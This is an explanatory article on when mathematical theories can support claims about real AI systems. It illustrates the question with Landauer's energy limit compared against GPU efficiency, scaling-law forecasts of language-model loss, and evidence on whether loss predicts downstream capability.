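# When formal theories can justify empirical claims about AI systems

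## What does it take for a formal theory to support a claim about a real system?

A formal theory is a mathematical theory whose conclusions follow by calculation or proof. Researchers and engineers rely on such theories to make claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A laboratory may estimate the accuracy of a large language model (a program that learns from text to predict more text) before training it, using a curve fitted to smaller models. Some writers on AI risk use theorems about rational choice to predict how very capable AI will behave. Programmers prove that software meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do, and physicists calculate the least energy a computation can use.

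When a formal theory is used to support a claim about a real system, the mathematics can be correct and the claim still false, because the system may differ from what the mathematics describes. This problem is much older than AI. Philosophers of science discuss it as the problem of how mathematics applies to the world, and much of their modern literature goes back to a 1960 article in which the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why mathematics works so well in the natural sciences. In AI, the problem is most pressing for deployed systems, meaning those in use with their real code, hardware, data and users.

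### From a theorem to a claim

A theorem has the form "if these premises hold, then this conclusion holds". Its proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but gives no evidence that the premises are true of any real system.

In a textbook theorem about choice, a person faces a finite list of options and, for any two of them, either prefers one or is indifferent. The preferences are also transitive, meaning that if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then they rank A at least as high as C. If these conditions hold, each option can be given a number so that whenever the person prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number.

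Now consider the claim that a certain chatbot ranks ten possible outcomes in this way. The theorem is about preferences, but a chatbot produces text, so a researcher has to decide what in the chatbot counts as a preference. It might be the option the chatbot names when a user asks it to choose between two. This decision is a bridging assumption, a claim that links a term or premise of the theory to something in the real system. The researcher can then test the theorem's premises by asking the chatbot about all 45 pairs of outcomes and checking whether its answers violate transitivity in any of the 120 triples. If they don't, the ranking follows. But if the answers change whenever the researcher swaps the order of the two options, the bridging assumption is in doubt, because the chatbot may be responding to the options' positions.

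Citing the theorem without doing this work gives the claim borrowed authority, meaning confidence in an empirical claim that is based on a theorem or law without evidence that the theorem or law applies. The opposite mistake is to infer from a false premise that the conclusion is false. That inference is sound in the example because the theorem also holds in reverse, so circular answers rule out a ranking. But most theorems hold in only one direction. For example, a program without loops or recursion always halts, but many programs with loops also halt.

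Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, gave a standard philosophical description of how mathematics is applied. Soto and Bueno (2019), in *A Framework for an Inferential Conception of Physical Laws*, set out its three steps and apply them to physics. Immersion maps the situation to a convenient mathematical structure, inference derives consequences within the mathematics, and interpretation translates those consequences back to the original situation. Immersion and interpretation both require bridging assumptions, and only inference is a matter of proof.

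The mapping can be partial. Soto and Bueno divide the relations in a structure into those known to hold, those known not to hold, and those not known either way. They also allow for surplus structure, which is mathematics that has no counterpart in the system. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can represent the chatbot's ranking of three options, but so can 1, 100 and 10,000, because the theorem fixes only which number is higher. The ratios between the numbers are surplus structure, so a commentator who concludes from them that the chatbot values one outcome a hundred times as much as another has mistaken a feature of the mathematics for a fact about the chatbot.

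In *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, Nguyen and Frigg (2017) object that accounts of this type assume, without explanation, that the target already has a structure. They propose using a physical description of the target to supply the structure to be mapped. This seems right for AI systems, because a chatbot is not already divided into options and preferences, and two researchers who describe it differently can apply the same theorem to different data.

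### Three grounds for trusting the result

Once we have mapped a theorem onto a real system, we can have three reasons to trust its conclusion about that system. The premises may be true of the system. They may be approximately true, and small errors in them may change the conclusion only slightly. Or the premises may be false, but the theory may have a good record of prediction.

Even in physics, people dispute how often a theory's premises hold outside the laboratory. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Nancy Cartwright (1994) argues that we should read Newton's law F = ma with the proviso that nothing interferes. Her example, taken from Otto Neurath, is a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across a square. Mechanics can model the bill as an unsupported object near the earth, which gives the force of gravity, but it has no model of the rest of the situation. An expert in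 fluid dynamics would first want to know whether the bill is flat or folded, crisp or crumpled, and Cartwright doubts that fluid dynamics gives experts enough of the right questions to ask in most real cases. She holds that when the available models fit this badly, the case does not refute the theory, because the theory does not apply to it.

Carl Hoefer replies in *For Fundamentalism* that present-day physics gives strong evidence for true, universal laws. The two disagree about whether some exact law governs the bill in principle, but on either view, nobody has the model needed to predict where it will land.

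Cartwright contrasts the banknote with an aeroplane. Physicists have to look for a model that fits the banknote, while engineers build the plane to fit models that they know work. Shielding also helps make a system fit a model. For example, hospitals that use very sensitive magnetic detectors to examine stroke patients do the examination in a small metal room, which keeps out magnetism from the surroundings. Similarly, designers of computer hardware shape a circuit so that its voltages settle near one of two levels, and the algebra of zeros and ones then describes it well. The behaviour of a trained language model is closer to the banknote, because training produces the behaviour first and researchers look for a theory of it afterwards.

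A theory's premises are often only approximately true of a real system, so applying the theory requires a reason to think that its conclusion is approximately true as well. For example, the school formula for a pendulum's period assumes a very small swing. The true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives when the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, and 18% longer at 90 degrees. A physicist can calculate this error and decide whether it matters. In other cases, a small departure from the premises can make the conclusion badly wrong. A proof that a program is correct assumes that memory returns what the program stored, and one flipped bit can make the program's output wrong by any amount.

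In one machine learning example, researchers measured how well an idealised theory approximates real networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and its width is the number of units in a layer. Theorists can show that the training of infinitely wide networks follows a simple linear equation. Infinite width is an idealisation, a premise known to be false of the real system but adopted to make the theory tractable. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position* that theorems about such limits rarely lead to observable predictions for real models, but names this one as an exception. If the theory carries over, a real network's predictions should match the equation early in training, and the match should improve with width and fade as the network's internal features change. Experiments on image-recognition networks in 2019 compared the equation with full training and found the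 early match. This is good evidence that the equation describes early training in wide networks, and it also shows where the equation stops being accurate.

The economist Milton Friedman defended the remaining ground, predictive success, in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that a theory's assumptions should be judged by whether they lead to accurate predictions of the phenomena the theory is meant to explain. In his example, an observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player solves equations, even though the player doesn't. Friedman added that every useful theory leaves out most of reality, so requiring realistic assumptions would rule out all useful theories. Commentators still disagree about whether he thought the truth of assumptions was completely irrelevant.

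Critics usually answer that a theory's record of success covers only past cases. People want to apply the theory to future cases, often under changed conditions, and to judge whether it will keep succeeding they need some idea of why it has succeeded. That means examining its assumptions, including the false ones. Cartwright makes a similar point about physics in *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine. She says that an induction needs grounds for its scope, and that extending it past them is "a kind of leap of faith". Much of Friedman's position is compatible with this objection. Successful prediction is evidence, particularly on held-out cases, which nobody used to build or fit the theory. This evidence is weaker for new cases that differ more from the old ones, but some theories with plainly false premises have kept predicting well over a wide range.

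### Kinds of formal theory

The theories that people apply to AI systems differ in which of these grounds they can offer.

A fitted regularity is a formula that researchers choose because it matches their data. The best-known examples in AI are scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Such a formula can show what to expect if the pattern continues.

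An idealised model starts from a simplified description of a mechanism and derives the consequences, as the theory of infinitely wide networks does. It can show what that mechanism would produce if nothing else affected the outcome.

Theorems about ideal agents define a standard of rational choice, such as consistency, and derive what an agent that meets it must be like. Whether a given machine meets that standard, or comes to meet it with more training, is an empirical question.

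A proof about a particular artefact, meaning one program or circuit, can show that the artefact as described in the proof meets its specification on every permitted input. Engineers have more control over whether its premises are true than they do with the other three kinds, because they can change the artefact until the premises hold.

### A worked example: Landauer's limit

Even true premises do not make a theory informative about practice. A limit from physics shows this with numbers.

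In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum price in energy. Erasure is logically irreversible: whether a memory cell held 0 or 1, it holds 0 afterwards, and nobody can recover the earlier value from the later one. By the second law of thermodynamics, this loss must be paid for with heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) reports that physicists confirmed the limit by experiment in 2012.

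Like any theorem, the limit applies only when its premise holds, and here the premise is that the operation loses information. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives the example of swapping two bits, which loses no information and so has a minimum energy requirement of zero. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which describes a chip design for robots that plan ahead, bases its energy bound on an explicit assumption that each step of the computation overwrites the previous state in memory. The bound falls to zero for an update that preserves all the information. Ordinary chips overwrite their contents constantly, so the premise holds for them.

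NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, an AI processor now in full production, at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on four-bit numbers. In a June 2026 datasheet for one system that uses the chip, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU. Dividing power by speed gives 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is 18 million times Landauer's figure for one bit. Both inputs are preliminary. The speed is also a peak value, so real work usually takes more energy per operation.

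The comparison still makes the chip look less efficient than it is, because one operation erases more than one bit. The number of bits erased per operation is a bridging assumption, and estimates vary widely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts it at between N and N log₂ N for an operation on N-bit numbers, or four to eight for four-bit numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the number of transistor switches, which can stand in for erased bits, though the two are not exactly the same. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) They start from a four-bit multiplier circuit of about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch in any one operation, and allow for control circuitry, which gives a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

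| Erased bits per four-bit operation | Basis | Landauer minimum (joules) | Rubin GPU's energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *Scenarios and branch points*, low | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.5 million |
| 8 | *Scenarios and branch points*, high | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.2 million |
| 30 | Ho and colleagues, low | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | Ho and colleagues, high | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of 750 depending on what is counted, and no physical law determines what to count. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency. At that rate, chips would take between 34 and 60 years to reach the limit, depending on the row, so it barely constrains the next decade's hardware. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

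Most of the gap comes from things that Landauer's argument leaves out. A computer must finish in a reasonable time, and *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that reaching the limit requires a system to stay in equilibrium throughout, so any computation in finite time uses more energy. A computer must also store bits reliably, which according to Ho and colleagues probably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy. Sending a bit across a chip by wire takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 200 million times Landauer's figure, although the principle sets no minimum energy for moving a bit because doing so erases nothing.

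Ho and colleagues included this energy use when they estimated the best efficiency that CMOS chips can reach. They put it at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 240 times what the Rubin GPU achieves at its peak. This estimate is much more useful than Landauer's limit for planning data centres, but it rests on much weaker premises. They had to guess how far supply voltages can fall (to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 volts) and how short wires can become, and they give a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. They also left out reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that conventional circuits lose as heat. A chip built from reversible circuits could exceed the estimate without breaking any law of physics.

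## When can scaling laws predict a larger model's loss?

Landauer's limit rests on well-tested physics but hardly constrains present-day chips. Scaling laws, by contrast, are fitted formulas that no agreed theory explains, yet laboratories use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

### The formula and how researchers fit it

Most scaling laws for language models concern pretraining loss. This is the average error of a base model, one trained only to predict text, in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of unseen text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p, so a model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.14.

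In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, the third is the loss added by limited data, and their sum is the excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the second term to 46% of its former size, and halving the third term takes 12 times as much data.

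To find the five unknown numbers, researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models with different combinations of N and D and record each model's final loss. A program then searches for the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit these losses. It usually compares logarithms, so that relative errors count, and measures the mismatch with the Huber loss. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. Because no equation gives the best values directly, the program starts from a grid of guesses, adjusts each one until no small change improves it, and keeps the best result. To extrapolate, the researchers put the N and D of a planned model into the fitted formula.

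The formula also gives a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given C a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The N that minimises the loss for a given C grows as C to the power b/(a + b), which is 0.45 with Hoffmann's exponents.

### How small errors grow

A hypothetical family of models has a loss floor of 1.70, and its largest member so far has a loss of 2.20, so its excess loss is 0.50. If the excess is proportional to compute^(−0.15), a thousand times more compute multiplies it by 0.355, and the forecast loss is 1.70 + 0.177 = 1.877. If the true exponent is −0.14, the excess will be about 7% larger than forecast, since 1000^0.01 ≈ 1.07.

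An error in the floor adds to this. Suppose the exponent of 0.15 is right but the true floor is 1.65. The excess at the edge of the fitted range is then 0.55, and the larger model's loss will be 1.845, which is 0.032 below the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains in general terms that uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithm of the distance grows, and that uncertainty about the floor adds to the error. The exponent and the floor are also hard to estimate separately, because a lower floor with a smaller exponent can produce nearly the same curve over the fitted range.

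Forecasters usually report errors as a percentage of total loss, which makes them look small because most of that total is the floor. The 7% error in excess loss is only 0.7% of total loss, but a developer would need about 1.6 times as much computing power to make up the difference.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73, so with 100 times as much compute, developers should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so the same increase in compute should go to a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much data. Their rule of thumb was 20 tokens per parameter. According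 to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Kaplan's rule led developers to train the early large language models on too little data.

Part of the disagreement was over what N counts. A language model contains a table, the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan's team left its parameters out. The omission matters little in a large model, but the embedding makes up more than half of any model with fewer than about 10 million other parameters, according to the formula for its size used in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024). (Chinchilla is the name of Hoffmann's law and of a model that his team trained.) Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's law was true and simulated 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan had used, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. When they left out the embedding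 and fitted a power law to the results, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's rule therefore roughly described small models counted that way, but it failed when people extended it to large ones. In the terms of the previous section, the two teams had made different bridging assumptions about N.

A simulation can show that the counting was enough to produce the discrepancy, but other causes may have contributed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained real models, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then removed the discrepancy step by step. They traced it to the computation used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need separate tuning at each scale. After these corrections, their results agreed very well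 with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's team had suggested a different cause, the schedule by which the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls during training, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential.

Hoffmann's team estimated the best split between model size and data by three methods, and the third, which fits the formula above, disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding the parameters had biased the law's predictions. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with the other methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) has since reported systematic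 biases in the second method, which fits parabolas to the losses at each compute budget. The practical advice has proved more reliable than the estimates behind it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the analysis in various ways and confirmed the original guidance.

### Forecasts of models trained later

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams each had a scaling law that fit their own runs well, so a good fit could not show which law would hold at larger scales. Checking each law's predictions against held-out runs is a much better test.

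One of the clearest tests comes from particle physics. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to sort jets (sprays of particles from collisions) into 210 classes. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 results from small models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each result was the best of several runs with different settings. They then trained five larger models, with 16 million to 397 million parameters, using up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The formula predicted the larger models' losses with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%.

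The five measured losses all lie between 0.758 and 0.786, so even a crude forecast could have come within a few percent. A harder test is to predict how much the loss falls from the smallest of the five models to the largest. The formula predicted a fall of 0.0240 and the measured fall was 0.0276, so the forecast was 13% too small, which is still a good result for an extrapolation this far. The comparison is imperfect because the five large runs went through the data about 2.8 times and the team reported training loss, which in later passes includes examples the model has already seen. The fit also put the loss floor, E, at practically zero. That value is wrong because some jets are truly ambiguous, but any floor up to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. The forecast still succeeded because these models were far from the floor.

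*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page from the open research project Marin, reports a stricter test for language models. The project registered its forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Registration prevents researchers from choosing a formula after seeing which one worked. The forecast used 300 times less computing power than the training run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of it. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes a law that also accounts for data quality and repetition. On models of up to 7 billion parameters and data mixtures left out of the fit, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%.

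Other tests have gone less well for Hoffmann's formula. Because it adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on hundreds of training runs and found that extra data helps large models more. They added one exponent to allow for the interaction:

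L(N, D) = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. They compared the two formulas on runs with both larger models and more data than any run in the fit. The runs came from Farseer, a collection published by another group, and from their own collection, SK-Grid. They repeated the comparison with the formulas fitted only to the runs that used the least compute, in which either the model or the dataset was small.

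| Runs used for the fit | Average error, Hoffmann's formula | Average error with the exponent k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, all sizes in the fitting range | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Farseer, cheapest runs only | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| SK-Grid, all sizes in the fitting range | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| SK-Grid, cheapest runs only | 14.6% | 1.2% |

The SK-Grid test had only three held-out runs and the Farseer test seven, so the exact errors deserve little weight. Still, the pattern is consistent with an idealisation that causes little error near the middle of the data and more towards the edges. The idealisation can distort the budget rule much more. Videau and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas give recommended ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold.

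Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula also cannot account for repeated data, because D does not distinguish a new example from one the model has seen before. It also implies that a larger model always has a lower loss, but a large network can memorise a small dataset and get worse on unseen text. They refitted the formula to five published collections of language-model runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each that used the most compute. The formula's typical error on the held-out runs was about 2% for two of the collections, 4% for a third, and 9 to 10% for the other two, one of which included many runs with repeated data. Their own formula, which has extra terms for repeated data and overfitting, had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests across language, images and physics.

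### Many curves fit the same runs

Even when the formula is suitable, the data may not determine its five numbers. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the usual fitting method to four published sets of runs, then searched for other values that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest budget in each set, the most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

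Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation does not always remove the spread. In one synthetic example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum gave forecasts that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, and they provide an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on that range.

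These results are compatible with the accurate forecasts described above. The factors compare the most extreme curves, so a typical error is smaller. The curve is also nearly flat at large computing budgets, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power. A laboratory can therefore forecast a planned run's loss quite accurately and still have little idea how much more computing power it would need to reach a slightly lower loss.

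A scaling law's accuracy also depends on how well researchers choose the small models' hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. Earlier surveys had found laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters unreliable, and Lourie and colleagues found that the main obstacle was hyperparameter choice. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, they could not find a scaling law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they found an accurate one.

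The formula describes the best loss that a model of a given size can reach, so fitting it to badly tuned runs violates a premise. This mistake is easy to make with small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. How parameters were counted mattered much less, and all six definitions that Lourie and colleagues tried gave a reasonable law. They were judging how well the formula matched the loss, while Pearce and Song were explaining the budget rule, so the two results need not conflict. Changing how N is counted can shift the rule considerably and still leave a usable forecast of loss.

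Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs each, the laws agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the floor varied widely. The same problem affected their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers, which differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. If each design had its own floor, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm did better at large, untested sizes, but if both had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm, partly because it was ahead in the range where they had data.

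### Does deriving the power law help?

A theory that explained why loss follows a power law might justify an extrapolation that nobody can yet test. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed one based on geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose that the data vary in d independent directions and that the network learns a smooth function of them by dividing the space into small cubes and using a linear approximation in each. Filling the space takes about (1/s)^d cubes of side s, so if N parameters can describe about N cubes, s is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation is proportional to s², and the loss above the floor is proportional to the square of that error, or s⁴, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

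Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts a scaling exponent of about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The prediction matched well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could control d. It was much less precise for language models. Kaplan's measured exponent of 0.076 implies that d is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the internal activity of a GPT-type model and got at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, which can be higher if the data have a simple structure. But the bound is of little use for forecasting. With d = 90, the exponent would be 0.044, and halving the loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,000 times with the measured exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the theory and again traced the exponents in the most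 realistic regime to the dimension of the data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, obtained a much sharper prediction from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n to the power −β. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit as a model uses more of the preceding text, and with n tokens of context, the remaining gap shrinks as n to the power −γ. In a dataset of P tokens, a model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which is about 1/√P, so the length of context that the model can learn to use grows as P to the power 1/(2β). Substituting this length for n in the second relation gives an excess loss that falls as P to the power −γ/(2β).

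For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141. Small language models trained on each collection had exponents that agreed with the predictions over most of the range tested. The predictions were not fitted to these learning curves, so the agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, although γ had to be estimated from the losses of trained models. The derivation also assumes that a model learns to use short contexts well before it has enough data to use longer ones. In the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

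Unlike a fitted curve, the theory also gives a reason to expect extrapolation to fail beyond a particular amount of data. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond it. If the mechanism is right, the exponent should change once there is enough data for a model to use contexts longer than about 32 tokens.

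Other mechanisms produce power laws too. Zhao and Ren derive one from a model in which language contains many features, each rarer and less important than the last, and a network learns each feature the first time it appears. The power law continues indefinitely if there are infinitely many features, but otherwise the loss eventually falls exponentially towards the floor. The power law in existing data is compatible with both versions and with the geometric theory. A derivation therefore adds support to an extrapolation only to the extent that researchers have checked its assumptions at the scale in question, and they have barely begun to check them for the largest language models.

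### What a fitted law is conditional on

Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, which includes the optimiser, the batch size and the method of choosing hyperparameters. Changing any of these can change all the fitted numbers.

The particle-physics results show how much the data can matter. Uslu and colleagues used the same formula as Hoffmann but got a data exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.28, and their best model size grows only as compute to the power 0.21. According to their fit, a physicist who applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would build a model more than a hundred times too large for the compute budget. The training recipe also matters, as the Kaplan-Hoffmann discrepancy showed, and a law fitted to one recipe does not limit what a better recipe can achieve. This is relevant to the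 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026, which the next section discusses.

Reliable prediction also depends on the range of the fitted runs, in both total computing power and the ratio of D to N. Many teams train all their small models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if D is always 20N and the exponents a and b are nearly equal, the size and data terms shrink together, so the fit can determine little more than their sum. The fitted law can still forecast a larger model at the same ratio, but it is unreliable at other ratios. In experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, designs with more varied combinations of size and data gave better held-out predictions in 97.3% of comparisons. Kricheli and colleagues also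 checked 24 published designs and found that 13 did not vary the ratio enough to separate the two terms well.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* notes that with a large enough compute budget, Hoffmann's formula predicts practically the irreducible loss, E, for any reasonable split between model size and data. The formula then no longer helps to choose a split.

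## Does a model's loss tell us what it can do?

Laboratories forecast a planned model's loss because they expect a model with lower loss to be more capable, for example at writing software or solving mathematical problems. Support for this expectation comes mostly from the record of past models, which is uneven, and less from a theorem about data compression that appears to support it. The issue became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use loss to help set limits on AI development.

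### Prediction and compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a base model is a compressor of text or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence is a mathematical fact, and a method called arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides it among the second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual tokens. If these were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the width is 1/128. The sender then transmits a binary number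 that identifies the interval, and the receiver repeats the divisions with the same model to recover the text.

Identifying an interval of width w takes less than −log₂ w + 2 bits, so 8 bits are enough in this example. The width is the product of the token probabilities, so −log₂ w is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, which is the model's total loss in bits. A loss of 0.76 nats per token is about 1.10 bits per token. Conversely, if a compressor encodes a text in k bits, we can give that text the probability 2⁻ᵏ, and Kraft's inequality ensures that the probabilities of all texts add up to at most 1.

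None of this mathematics measures ability. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token text are the answers to hard problems. One new model raises the probability of each answer from 0.1 to 0.9 and predicts everything else as before. Another leaves the answers at 0.1 but makes each of the other 990 tokens about 2.2% more probable. Both models lower the average loss by 0.022 nats and shorten the compressed text by about 32 bits, but only the first has become better at the problems.

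It is still plausible that a model with lower loss can do more, because some tokens, such as the output of a program, are hard to predict without working something out. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by learning harder ones. But how much ability a given reduction brings is an empirical question, and citing the equivalence to answer it would be borrowed authority.

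### How often task scores follow loss

Researchers use the term "downstream tasks" for the tests that people care about, such as answering questions. Earlier studies had found that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to do equally well on these tasks, even if they differ in size or in the amount of training data. Some also found that scores follow a simple curve, such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

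where y is the score, x is the loss on a fixed set of unseen text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. If this holds, plotting the score against exp(c·x) gives a straight line that researchers can extend to larger models.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took the 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models in a 2024 study and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, came close to a straight line. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump.

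A model's performance on a task can jump suddenly even when its predictions improve smoothly. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.90, it completes the task 12% of the time. Its success rate rises to 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Scoring a task differently removes some jumps, but Lourie and colleagues cite other work in which jumps remained.

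The choice of unseen text used to measure loss can also change the result. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, switching between the two texts reversed which group appeared better. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it predict code badly even if they are good with English.

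Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks used in both Gadre's study and another team's, measuring loss on C4 for 200 saved versions of the other team's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Trends differed between the two studies on three of the tasks, including CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. On CommonsenseQA, Gadre's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other team's followed a clean curve. The two teams had offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

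The BoolQ case is a reason not to read 39% as the chance that a capability of today's largest models is predictable. Some tasks in the sample might show a trend if researchers tested models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also say better methods may make these forecasts more reliable. Still, their results show that a forecaster has to check each task separately, using the same test format and data as the forecast.

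### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki's article gives the log-perplexity, which is another name for loss, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

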